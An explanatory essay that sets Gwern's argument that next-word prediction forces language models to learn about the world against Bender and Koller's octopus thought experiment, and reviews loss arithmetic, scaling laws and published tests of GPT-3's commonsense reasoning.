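# Gwern's reply to the claim that language models need grounding or a body

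## The objection up to 2020: symbols, bodies and the octopus

Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous researcher and writer whom the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel counts among the first people to see how far language models would improve with scale. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing. At each point in that writing, the model gives a probability to every word or word-fragment that could come next, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the one the writer used would have received a slightly higher probability. To produce text, the finished model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the end and repeats.

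GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion of these internal numbers. Gwern stressed in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that it was trained only to predict the next word in a large body of Internet text, yet it could translate, do some arithmetic and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Its training data contained no images, sound, video or robot data.

Gwern argued in 2020 that predicting text well enough forces a model to learn a great deal about the world. In July of that year, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Gwern's essay mentions neither them nor embodiment, the older idea that intelligence needs a body. Readers have to piece together his reply to both from passages in the essay and from the pages where he recorded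 his GPT-3 experiments.

### Symbols and bodies

The worry is older than neural language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself, and not just to the people who read its output. His example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters. Harnad thought this would be difficult but not hopeless for an adult who already speaks another language. Code-breakers and decipherers of ancient scripts do something similar, drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for a learner with no first language, and he believed a machine that handles only symbols is in the same position.

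The learner lacks grounding, a connection between symbols and the things they refer to that does not run only through other symbols. Harnad argued that a modest stock of words tied directly to perception could be enough to define the rest. A person who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and then identify the first zebra she sees. His main target was AI that manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and he proposed using neural networks to connect names to sensory input.

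The roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted more than that. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which says that an intelligent system must be connected to the physical world through sensors and actuators (motors, wheels, arms). Typed input and output did not count. The system had to extract all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. Brooks had two kinds of reason for requiring a body. One came from building robots. He argued that the world "is its own best model", always complete and up to date, so a machine that senses it often enough needs little internal description of it. His robot Allen kept out of people's way simply by treating each sonar echo as a push in the opposite direction.

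The other reason was evolutionary. On Brooks's timeline, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, humans 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move about and sense its surroundings. But the timeline shows only that language came quickly to animals that already had bodies, and leaves open whether something without a body could acquire it another way. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposes programs that act inside an operating system or a database, which are real environments with no physical body in them.

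Discussions of grounding tend to run together three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false:

- The *reference claim*: a system's words refer to things only if something besides words connects the system to those things.
- The *performance claim*: a system without that connection will fail at some tasks that people can do, including tasks that consist entirely of reading and writing.
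- The *body claim*: the connection requires a body that senses and acts.

In 1980, for instance, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese convincingly by following a rulebook but understands none of it. Searle conceded that a system could perform well but doubted that it would understand. Test scores can count for or against the performance claim, but they hardly bear on the reference claim, because its defender can always answer that the system passed without understanding anything.

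### Bender and Koller's argument

The paper grew out of a quarrel on Twitter. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she was tired of people insisting to her that language models really do understand, and that Koller suggested writing a peer-reviewed version of her answer to put an end to it. (By her own account it did not.) The argument rests on definitions, and it goes in steps:

1. Form is anything observable about language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands.
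2. People produce form for a purpose, their communicative intent, and the intent concerns something outside language. "Open the window!" concerns a window. An intent can also concern something abstract, such as a bank account, or a world that exists only in the speaker's mind.
3. Meaning is the relation between the two. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, then meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which someone can use the expression e to evoke the intent i.
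4. To understand an expression is to recover i, given e.
5. Listeners get there with the help of a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, the part that stays constant from one use to the next. They work out s from e, then use the situation and their guesses about the speaker's mind to get from s to i. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", knowledge of English alone will not put the hand inside the coat.
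6. The training data of a language model contain only the expressions. Neither the intents nor the conventional meanings appear there, so the data carry too little signal for a model to learn M or C.

Much of this follows from the definition. If meaning pairs form with something that is not form, then data consisting only of form lacks half of every pair. The further claim that the missing half cannot be learned from the data needs defending.

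Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, questioned this point in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He observed that machine learning routinely recovers unobserved quantities. A hidden Markov model, for example, treats a sequence of observations as the product of hidden states, and fitting the model can sometimes recover those states from the observations alone. Matching the recovered states to the real ones then takes far less information than learning everything from scratch. Michael admitted that his example makes the strong assumption that the learner already knows what general kind of process produced the data.

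### The octopus and the Java program

Bender and Koller illustrate their conclusion with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who knows no English and cannot observe either island, taps the cable. He is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. He also notices which words turn up in similar contexts. But he has never observed the things the words stand for, so if he were shown a row of objects, he could not pick out the one a word refers to. One day he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

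The octopus can probably manage small talk. In Bender's lecture slides, one islander remarks on a pretty sunset and the other replies that it reminds them of lava lamps. People exchange messages like these mainly for company, so a reply only has to fit what came before.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so he cannot build the catapult and see how it behaves. Bender and Koller predict that he will copy what B used to say in reply to similarly worded messages and send "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this. If she does, they argue, it is because she assumes O is a person with something to say and supplies the meaning herself.

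Finally an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. Here O fails. The task calls for an accurate mapping from words to real things, along with "reasoning and creative thinking", and A would see through him if the bear did not reach her first. (Bender and Koller also put the plea to GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and got nothing a person could use.)

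It is not obvious that O must fail for the reason given. The scene tests improvisation as well as grounding, and poor improvisation alone would explain a useless reply. Making O hyper-intelligent is presumably meant to rule that out, but it also makes the failure harder to believe. B cannot see the bear either, and B's help would also consist only of text. B does know what a stick is like to hold, but the dispute is about whether a clever enough reader could work out the relevant facts about sticks from what people write about them.

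In a conference chat that Michael quotes, Bender said it does not much matter when O could fool A, since the story is meant to show what O's input lacks. Her argument therefore rests mainly on the claim about reference. Koller also stood by the prediction that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form. Michael noted that this prediction commits anyone to very little, because no number of passed tests can refute the claim that some test exists which the system will fail.

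Bender and Koller use a second thought experiment to separate language from general cleverness. They define the meaning of a program in the programming language Java as the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, then asks it to run a program and report the result. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and unfair, and say that this is their point. The test is impossible because the training data leave out what the programs take in and produce.

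Colleagues had already pointed out a flaw in this argument. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller granted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them, and they counted that as partial grounding. Michael replied that nobody needs to equip it. To predict well what follows `assertEquals(f(x),`, a model mostly has to work out the value of f(x), so running the code becomes part of predicting the text.

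Michael seems to have the stronger argument, which matters because Java was supposed to be the clear-cut case. Bender and Koller can still insist that unit tests are grounding, but then ordinary text files contain some grounding, and "trained only on form" no longer accurately describes a model trained on everything programmers upload.

### Other data, and more data

Bender and Koller concede that a system could conceivably learn meaning from training data that combine form with grounding of some kind, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intended. They mention photographs alongside text, dialogues with a record of whether the speaker was understood, and measurements of where a listener was looking. But the form has to be linked to the grounding. In a companion to the Java case, a model trained on a large amount of English and a separate set of unlabelled photos still cannot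 say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

Bender and Koller assert the reference claim and a guarded version of the performance claim, but their argument does not need the body claim that Brooks made. For Java, the missing grounding would be a table of inputs and outputs, and for English it could be a set of captioned pictures.

Bender and Koller's section on children is in tension with their openness elsewhere to data such as video. They cite reports that Dutch children who watch German television do not pick up German, and that infants in English-speaking homes learn to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from television or radio. They conclude that since children do not learn meaning from form alone, nobody should expect machines to. But television supplies pictures together with speech, so if the children's failure carried over to machines, it would count just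 as much against learning from video. It is safer to treat these findings as facts about how children learn.

The next question is how much grounding a system needs. Michael imagines that O has worked out from text alone where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those words look like. O then comes ashore, and A shows him examples of the end points. O can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has shown him lavender. Michael says O learnt the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender accepted something close to this in the chat, saying that a toehold plus the patterns in language could in principle get a learner a long way. The example resembles Harnad's zebra, except that the description comes before the perception.

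More text does not help in Bender and Koller's view, since O could listen for as long as he likes without learning meaning. They also doubt that he could keep up the act without it. People constantly form new intents about changing circumstances, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This assumes that a system without meaning can only use a lookup table. Gwern's pretraining thesis denies that assumption, since he holds that good enough prediction forces a model to learn the reasoning and knowledge behind the text.

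They also discuss a possible result that would seem to contradict them. Some translation systems learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentence pairs. If these ever became as accurate as systems that learn from human translations, Bender and Koller write, it might turn out that accurate translation does not require understanding. That answer is consistent with their definitions. It also shows how someone could keep the reference claim whatever the result, by conceding that tasks people used to think depended on meaning do not.

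O's training data are also unusual because they come from only two people. Unlimited listening time gives him more text but not much more variety, and castaways who have never met a bear may never mention one. GPT-3 learnt from Internet text by a vast number of writers on every sort of subject. As Bender and Koller say, this difference is irrelevant to the reference claim, because if text as such lacks the link to things, so does all the text in the world. But it matters a good deal to the performance claim, because much of the reader's confidence that O will be helpless comes from picturing how little two islanders' messages would reveal about bears. An octopus that tapped every cable in the world might still not recognise a bear on sight, but it would have read what rangers, hikers and hunters tell each other about driving one off.

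## Gwern's argument in 2020: what prediction forces a model to learn

The octopus can keep up a conversation for a while because small talk is easy to predict. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argues that once a model has learnt everything easy, it can improve only by learning the background that people take for granted. He writes that their writings and videos "implicitly rely on logic, causality, object permanence, history". (Object permanence is the fact that things go on existing when nobody is looking at them.) For example, a novelist who puts a gun in a drawer in chapter one does not explain in chapter five that it is still there, but what the characters do then depends on it. A model can learn spelling and stock phrases by counting, but avoiding the errors that remain takes some grasp of this background. Gwern calls this argument the pretraining thesis, after pretraining, the long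 first stage in which a model learns to predict its data.

### From 8 bits to 0.7

The training program gives each prediction a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the character that came next. The penalty is 0 if p is 1, 1 if p is one half, and 2 if p is a quarter. The loss is the average penalty. A model that has learned nothing gives equal probability to all 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store a character, so its penalty is always log₂ 256 = 8 bits.

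Gwern describes the descent from there in stages. He based the numbers on watching small networks learn to write one character at a time, and he warns in a footnote that they are only illustrative.

| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learnt | What its text looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | Random bytes |
| About 5 | How common each letter and the space are | Gibberish made of letters and digits |
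| 3–4 | Which words exist; punctuation, plurals, possessives | Correctly spelt nonsense |
| Under 3 | Which words turn up together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" | Still nonsense, but on a topic |
| About 2 | How words like "after" relate the words around them | Sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns, imitation of genres | Human-sounding for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Whatever people know that helps them predict text | Indistinguishable from human writing |

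The human figure is near the bottom of the range Gwern quotes, 0.6 to 1.3 bits. Claude Shannon estimated that range in 1951 by asking people to guess upcoming characters.

One of Gwern's examples shows how little the later stages of learning reduce a model's loss. Any reader notices the difference between "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ..." and the same sentence with "she". A model that has learned nothing about names and pronouns gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each, so its loss on the pronoun is 1 bit. A model that has mastered them has almost no loss there. The version with "she" is 73 characters long, so this mastery reduces the loss by about 1/73 of a bit per character, or 0.014 bits. Counting letters, at the top of the table, reduced it by 3 bits per character, roughly 220 times as much.

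Subtler knowledge saves even fewer bits. Gwern mentions a story in which someone is alive and then, ten sentences later, dead. If keeping track of this saves one bit every 10,000 characters (about 1,700 words), it lowers the loss by only 0.0001 bits per character. But a mistake about who is dead ruins a story. The loss measures how often a piece of knowledge helps, not how much a reader minds when it is missing. Gwern therefore thinks the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable. He points out by comparison that nearly everyone handles nearly all of life's small choices equally well, but a single bad one out of millions can put a person in jail.

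The same arithmetic makes this knowledge hard to acquire. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, and a reduction of 0.0001 bits barely affects that average. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists as a limitation that the training objective weights every word-fragment equally, regardless of importance. It also reports that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Gwern's own example of a serious remaining error is predicting that ice cream will melt in the freezer.

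There is some evidence from image models that small improvements in loss can reflect a lot of learning about meaning. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of different sizes to predict images pixel by pixel, then retrained them to name what the images showed. Larger models kept getting better at naming even where their prediction loss had almost stopped falling. But a language model also lowers its loss by memorising phone numbers and the habits of particular bloggers, and we can't tell those improvements from the ones Gwern cares about by looking at the loss alone.

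### Why not just memorise?

Bender and Koller assumed that a system without meaning would have to store endless pairs of message and reply. Gwern grants that networks start out doing something like this. "Neural nets are lazy", he writes, and they learn superficial patterns first because those are quickest to learn. For example, a network could probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space it needs to represent a general procedure for addition, so memorising a small set of sums takes less space than learning to add. But the Internet contains far too many sums to memorise. As examples accumulate, the table of stored answers either grows impossibly large or gets new sums wrong, and eventually the simplest way to predict the data is to add.

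The argument depends on this step, because it gives a reason why pressure to predict should produce general knowledge. It holds only if the data are too varied to memorise, the model is large enough to hold the general procedure, and training goes on long enough to find it. Gwern offers it as a plausible account and admits that researchers were still debating why large networks generalise at all.

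### What a perfect score would prove

The loss splits into two parts. Let P be the distribution of text that people actually produce and Q the distribution that the model predicts. Then

L = H(P) + D(P ‖ Q).

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor, such as what name a novelist will give a character. D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if Q and P are the same. Training can reduce only D(P ‖ Q). H(P), the lowest achievable loss, depends on how much preceding text the model can see. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, a 2026 paper, the best achievable loss is the entropy of the next piece of text given the pieces before it, and more context never raises that entropy.

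Nobody knew in 2020 how close GPT-3 was to the lowest possible loss. Henighan and colleagues wrote that even the largest language models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. Gwern's 0.7 measures how well people guess, and people are not ideal predictors, so it is not the lowest possible loss either. A model could average 0.7 by beating people at dates and Latin names while reasoning worse than they do. Gwern rules this out by asking for a model that predicts as well as the reader "for every string", which is far more demanding than matching people's average.

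An average loss measured on one collection of text can't be applied to another. *The Pile* (2021), which presents a large collection of books, papers, web pages and code, reports GPT-3's loss on the whole collection as 0.718 bits per byte. That is almost exactly Gwern's figure for humans, although Gwern estimated that GPT-3 was still making about twice the error of a human. GPT-3's loss also varied within the collection. It was 0.56 on computer code and 2.02 on a set of mathematical problems.

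Suppose the divergence did reach zero. The model's continuations would be statistically the same as people's, and if pleas for help with bears occur in P, it would answer them as usefully as people do. Gwern asks how anyone could then deny that the model understands. To infer understanding from this match, he needs a further premise, which might be called the *behavioural premise*: whatever predicts text as well as someone who understands it, on every text, understands it too. He nearly states this premise when he writes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

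Bender and Koller would reject the premise, because P is a distribution over expressions alone. By their definition of meaning, a model with Q = P has still not recovered any intent. They could argue, as they did about translation, that prediction turned out not to require understanding. Measuring loss will not settle that disagreement. Gwern seems not to mind much, since he adds in brackets that such a model could at least replace people in any job that consists of writing text.

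Real models only approach zero divergence, which leaves a second gap in the argument. The divergence weights each situation by how often it comes up, so a model can handle a one-in-a-billion message very badly with almost no effect on its divergence. People rarely write messages like A's about the bear, so a low loss alone doesn't guarantee that a model can handle them. Gwern has to rely on the argument about addition, that a model that has learnt the general procedure can apply it to new cases.

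### His doubts, and what GPT-3 changed

Gwern called the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him because it felt "too much like a magic trick". Computer scientists know many methods that can solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe, and he thought prediction might be another. Learning the subtle patterns might take more text than exists. Existing models might also be far too small, have the wrong design for abstraction, or keep absorbing surface facts without ever getting beyond them.

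GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, mainly because it improved about as much as earlier results predicted. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. Its formula for a model with N parameters (adjustable numbers) is L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant. Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Gwern had suspected that the curve was starting to bend and that models beyond about 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the curve after extending it to about 100 times more computation. GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

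Gwern took this as support for the scaling hypothesis. The strong form of this hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that keeps improving with size, they can train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. The pretraining thesis is about what a low enough loss would require of a model, and the scaling hypothesis adds that models will reach that loss just by being made larger. Gwern contrasted the scaling hypothesis with a view he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, that researchers would have to find the right algorithm for each part of the mind one by one.

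The curves were a weaker guide than they seemed. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason for their shape unclear, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local fits to data, which can change between regimes. They also predict only loss. Gwern asked what a further fall in loss would bring and answered "I don't know", adding that as far as he could tell, nobody else knew either.

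### Did GPT-3 halve the loss?

Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had halved the loss. The two figures appear to be in different units. For GPT-2, he used a chart that puts its perplexity near 10 and took log₂ 10, which gives 3.32 bits. (A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.) For GPT-3, he used a formula fitted to its training, 2.57 × C^−0.048, with C = 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. Henighan and colleagues give an equivalent formula in nats, which use the natural logarithm instead of log₂. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

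GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives the same value for a model of that size. The fall from 2.30 to 1.73 nats (3.32 to 2.50 bits) is about 25%. These losses are per token, the word fragment that a GPT model predicts, so they cannot be compared directly with the per-character figures in the table.

The two models' figures also come from different test texts. *The Pile* scores both models on the same documents and reports 1.047 bits per byte for GPT-2 and 0.718 for GPT-3, a fall of 31%. GPT-3 was unlikely to halve the loss, because it was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies that halving would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

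The slip does little harm to Gwern's argument. If GPT-3's new abilities came with a fall in loss of a quarter to a third, then a given reduction in loss brought more ability than he thought. But the slip does change how to interpret his forecast. He calculated that a successor with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would reach a loss of 1.24, about 28% below GPT-3's, and presented this as a smaller step than the last one, when it would have been about the same size. The slip doesn't affect his estimate that reaching human level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, because that assumes only that people make half GPT-3's error. He himself called that extrapolation irresponsible.

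### Success in the limit and success at feasible scale

The most careful reply was *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), in which the blogger nostalgebraist accepted most of the argument. Nostalgebraist agreed that loss would keep falling, that it might reach the entropy of text, and that a model that captured every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. But none of this determines how soon a model would gain those abilities. They might need ten times more computation. Or they might appear only with the last tiny reduction in loss, which would be too small to measure without vastly larger test sets, and then the pretraining thesis would be true but of no practical use.

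The argument therefore depends on whether models were already becoming more intelligent with each feasible step, and nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 showed this. On most tasks in its own paper, GPT-3 worked from examples in its prompt and did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. The examples might also teach GPT-3 less than they seem to. Nobody learns French from a hundred sentence pairs, so if a model translates better after seeing them, it had presumably learned French already and the examples only indicated that the task was translation. Brown and colleagues had left open how much of the improvement came from learning the task and how much from recognizing it. After reading tens of thousands of samples, nostalgebraist thought that larger models made the same senseless mistakes as small ones, only less often, and predicted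 that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not.

The objection was logically sound and identified the weakest step in Gwern's case, but the forecast was wrong. (By November 2021 nostalgebraist no longer stood by the whole post, and had added a note about early results in which some abilities did appear suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.) In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reports the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. That is less than a quarter below GPT-3.5's loss, so the abilities evidently did not all depend on a last small reduction in loss that models could not reach. Losses have also kept falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting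 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has dropped about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Prediction alone does not explain all of the gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated in November 2026 that among reasoning models whose parameters are public, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. Some of these models also learnt from images. The record since 2020 therefore answers the worry about feasible scale, but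 it does not show what predicting text can achieve alone.

### Other data, and the body

Gwern did not think text was the best training data. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he calls GPT-3's data a "single impoverished modality", meaning one kind of data and a poor sample of it, since it was text scraped from web pages and left out even PDFs. His point is that GPT-3 did so well despite this and other handicaps, including an outdated design and crude methods of generating text. He also cites early work in which models that learnt from pictures and text together formed better representations from less data.

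GPT-3's makers, Brown and colleagues, were more worried than Gwern. They wrote that large language models are "not grounded in other domains of experience", such as video or physical interaction, and so lack a great deal of context about the world. They expected pure prediction to hit limits, and suggested adding images "to provide grounding and a better model of the world". Gwern refers readers to the same section of their paper for ways in which GPT-3 "might work better", treating the limits it describes as improvements still to be made.

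He also asked whether the improvements might soon lead people to discuss a scheme that would seem "ludicrously farfetched" in 2020. A model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would be trained on 100 times the data, including video, text, photos and robotics. It would form the core of an agent that learns and plans like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and works on thousands of tasks at once. A note in the text, signed "Editor" and dated 19 October 2025, gives the answer "Roughly, yes" without naming any systems.

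The essay never mentions embodiment or grounding. Of the three claims about them, its argument bears most directly on the performance claim, which predicts failures even at reading and writing. If the feel of a stick or the habits of bears affect what people write, then a model without sensors can lower its loss by learning about them. But training can force a model to learn only what makes a difference to the text, so prediction can't reveal differences in experience between two people who would write exactly the same words.

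The argument counts against the reference claim only if one accepts the behavioural premise, which Bender and Koller deny. It is not a direct argument against the body claim. Gwern lists robotics between photos and supervised learning as one more source of data, and doesn't suggest that it differs in kind from the others. Brooks wanted machines to sense and move first and expected language to follow easily, whereas Gwern expected a model trained on recorded data to come first, and engineers to plug it into robots and other systems that needed an understanding of the world. In a later appendix, he points to a robot that fetched a can of Coke as directed by a language model, and argues that a model that has never "experienced the real world" can still learn to act in it by imitating people who have.

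## Tests of text-only models, from GPT-3 onward

Anyone with access to a language model could try Bender and Koller's examples. In the appendices to their paper, they gave GPT-2 the islander's plea for help against a bear, and then the words "Three plus five equals". They argued that a sum like this requires interpreting language into an external world, the world of arithmetic. After five attempts, they concluded that GPT-2 couldn't do such sums, and argued that neither could "any pure LM", a language model trained only on text.

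Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic was already wrong when their paper came out in July 2020. Brown and colleagues had reported in May that GPT-3, given a few worked examples, got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. They searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorising does not explain the results. Bender and Koller had predicted that a model would not get the answer, though they could still say, as they had about translation, that GPT-3 answers correctly without understanding.

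Answers to the bear question are harder to score. Gwern, who published a rebuttal in 2020, maintains that language models could already handle the original prompts that year. He also thinks the bear question is badly posed. The usual North American advice is to fight back against a black bear but play dead if a grizzly attacks, so advice on making weapons from sticks could get the islander killed. Bender and Koller never said which answer they wanted. According to Gwern, models answer correctly when the question names the kind of bear.

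He overstates this a little, because a useful reply could cover both kinds of bear in two sentences. But the example suits his case well, since most people know this rule only from leaflets and park websites.

Some years later, Gwern argued online that the octopus paper's testable claims had "generally all been falsified", though he misremembered part of the paper, thinking the octopus eavesdropped on chess games. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also thought the paper was wrong, replied that only the claim about arithmetic had clearly failed. He read the octopus as having seen little besides trivial notes, and doubted that people raised on such notes would do better. He also expected a model trained on Java with every trace of inputs and outputs removed to fail at predicting outputs, but found this uninteresting because developers can train on more varied data. Gwern answered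 that the islanders discuss all sorts of things, and that small talk is only where the octopus does best.

Greenblatt seems to be right that GPT-3's answers can't show what an octopus would learn from two castaways, but those answers are evidence against the claim that the models people build would fail as the octopus does.

### What a failed prompt proves

Gwern's rule for such tests is that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A short prompt could be the start of many kinds of text. If a tester asks how many eyes a horse has and GPT-3 continues with a knock-knock joke, the tester has learnt very little about what GPT-3 knows about horses. Gwern compares this to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the examiner, since the child is unlikely to do well by accident but could easily do badly on purpose.

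He attributes most failures to one of four causes:

- The prompt is misleading or gives too few examples.
- The model can take in too little text at once.
- GPT-3 reads text in fragments that can hide the letters or digits a task depends on.
- The program picks each next piece partly at random, and one unlucky pick can spoil an answer.

There were good reasons to take this seriously in 2020. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 scored below chance in its makers' own paper, but better prompts later raised its score above 70%. The framing of a prompt can also matter. In the online discussion *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a user retried questions that the psychologist Gary Marcus had used against GPT-2, but first told GPT-3 that it was talking to Stephen Hawking, who answers "clearly and correctly". When the user asked how many cookies there are on two plates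 with one cookie each, GPT-3 replied, "Two, of course." The introduction contains no arithmetic and only makes a correct answer a more likely continuation.

Gwern applied the same reasoning to a trick prompt that one critic offered as evidence about symbol grounding. The prompt was a numbered list of rules for completing the text, including a rule against lists, and it broke off in the middle of rule 11. GPT-3 finished the sentence with a remark about a children's novel and then added more numbered items. The critic concluded that GPT-3 had treated the instructions merely as text. Gwern objected that no completion was clearly right, because the instructions had not ended, and suggested trying the prompt on people. Some readers wrote replies that followed most of the rules, but they knew it was a test. GPT-3's task was to predict how the document would continue, and more rules were a reasonable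 guess.

The half of the rule about presence also needs care, because a single success is strong evidence only when the answer would be hard to hit by luck and the prompt did not give it away. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* warns that users naturally retry until they like the answer, and trim off whatever spoils it. If a question has two possible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, chance of getting it right at least once in five tries.

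Gwern writes that the question is "whether any prompt works". This makes his position very hard to refute, because no finite number of failures can show that no prompt works. Michael had objected on the same grounds to Koller's prediction that some test would expose the octopus.

Despite his rule, Gwern did draw a conclusion from one of GPT-3's failures. He tried to teach it parity, which means saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. He checked the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two answers as well as the answers it produced, and the probabilities stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. He accepted that GPT-3 was learning nothing from the examples. This is evidence that GPT-3 could not do the task, at least when asked that way. Other users then got better results by spelling out a procedure in the prompt, but the more of the method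 a prompt supplies, the less we can infer from a success about what the model learnt in training.

### The 157 trials

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published the best-known set of failures. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) lists 157 trials from August 2020. A colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran them because OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access. Marcus and Davis wrote the opening of a small story, had GPT-3 continue it, and judged whether the continuation made sense. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

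They rightly called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them on *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out every prompt that the game answered reasonably. The 45% success rate therefore covers only questions that a related system had already failed.

They ran most prompts twice. At a temperature of 0, GPT-3 always adds the likeliest next piece. At 0.7, which Summers-Stay preferred, it sometimes picks a less likely one. Splitting the first 45 trials on their list by setting gives a very lopsided result:

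| Trials | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, all 157 | 71 | 70 | 16 |
| First 45: temperature 0 (23 trials) | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| First 45: temperature 0.7 (22 trials) | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 2022 rerun, 80 prompts | 40 | 32 | 8 |

The gap fits Gwern's suspicion of random sampling. Part of it may come from length, since the answers at temperature 0.7 were often longer and so had more chances for error. In one trial, GPT-3's answer correctly has the sack of potatoes moved off the flour, but then adds that someone has stolen the butter.

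Other failures have little to do with sampling, since they occur at both settings. GPT-3 recommends drying out flour soaked by a night of heavy rain, and it describes digging through dishwashing detergent to reach the flour underneath. It is less clear that the most famous example is a failure. Someone with a bad cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." This is absurd as a claim about grape juice, but less absurd as a guess about the story. Gwern points out that readers expect details to matter, and writers rarely mention that a character can't smell his drink unless something is wrong with it.

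In their magazine article about the trials, Marcus and Davis (2020) concluded that GPT-3's performance was unreliable and its causal understanding shaky. Gwern's rule does not address the complaint about reliability. A model that gave the right advice about bears one time in three would satisfy Gwern but be of little use to someone facing a bear. Marcus and Davis could therefore agree with Gwern on every transcript and still disagree about GPT-3, because they were asking what it usually did rather than what it could do.

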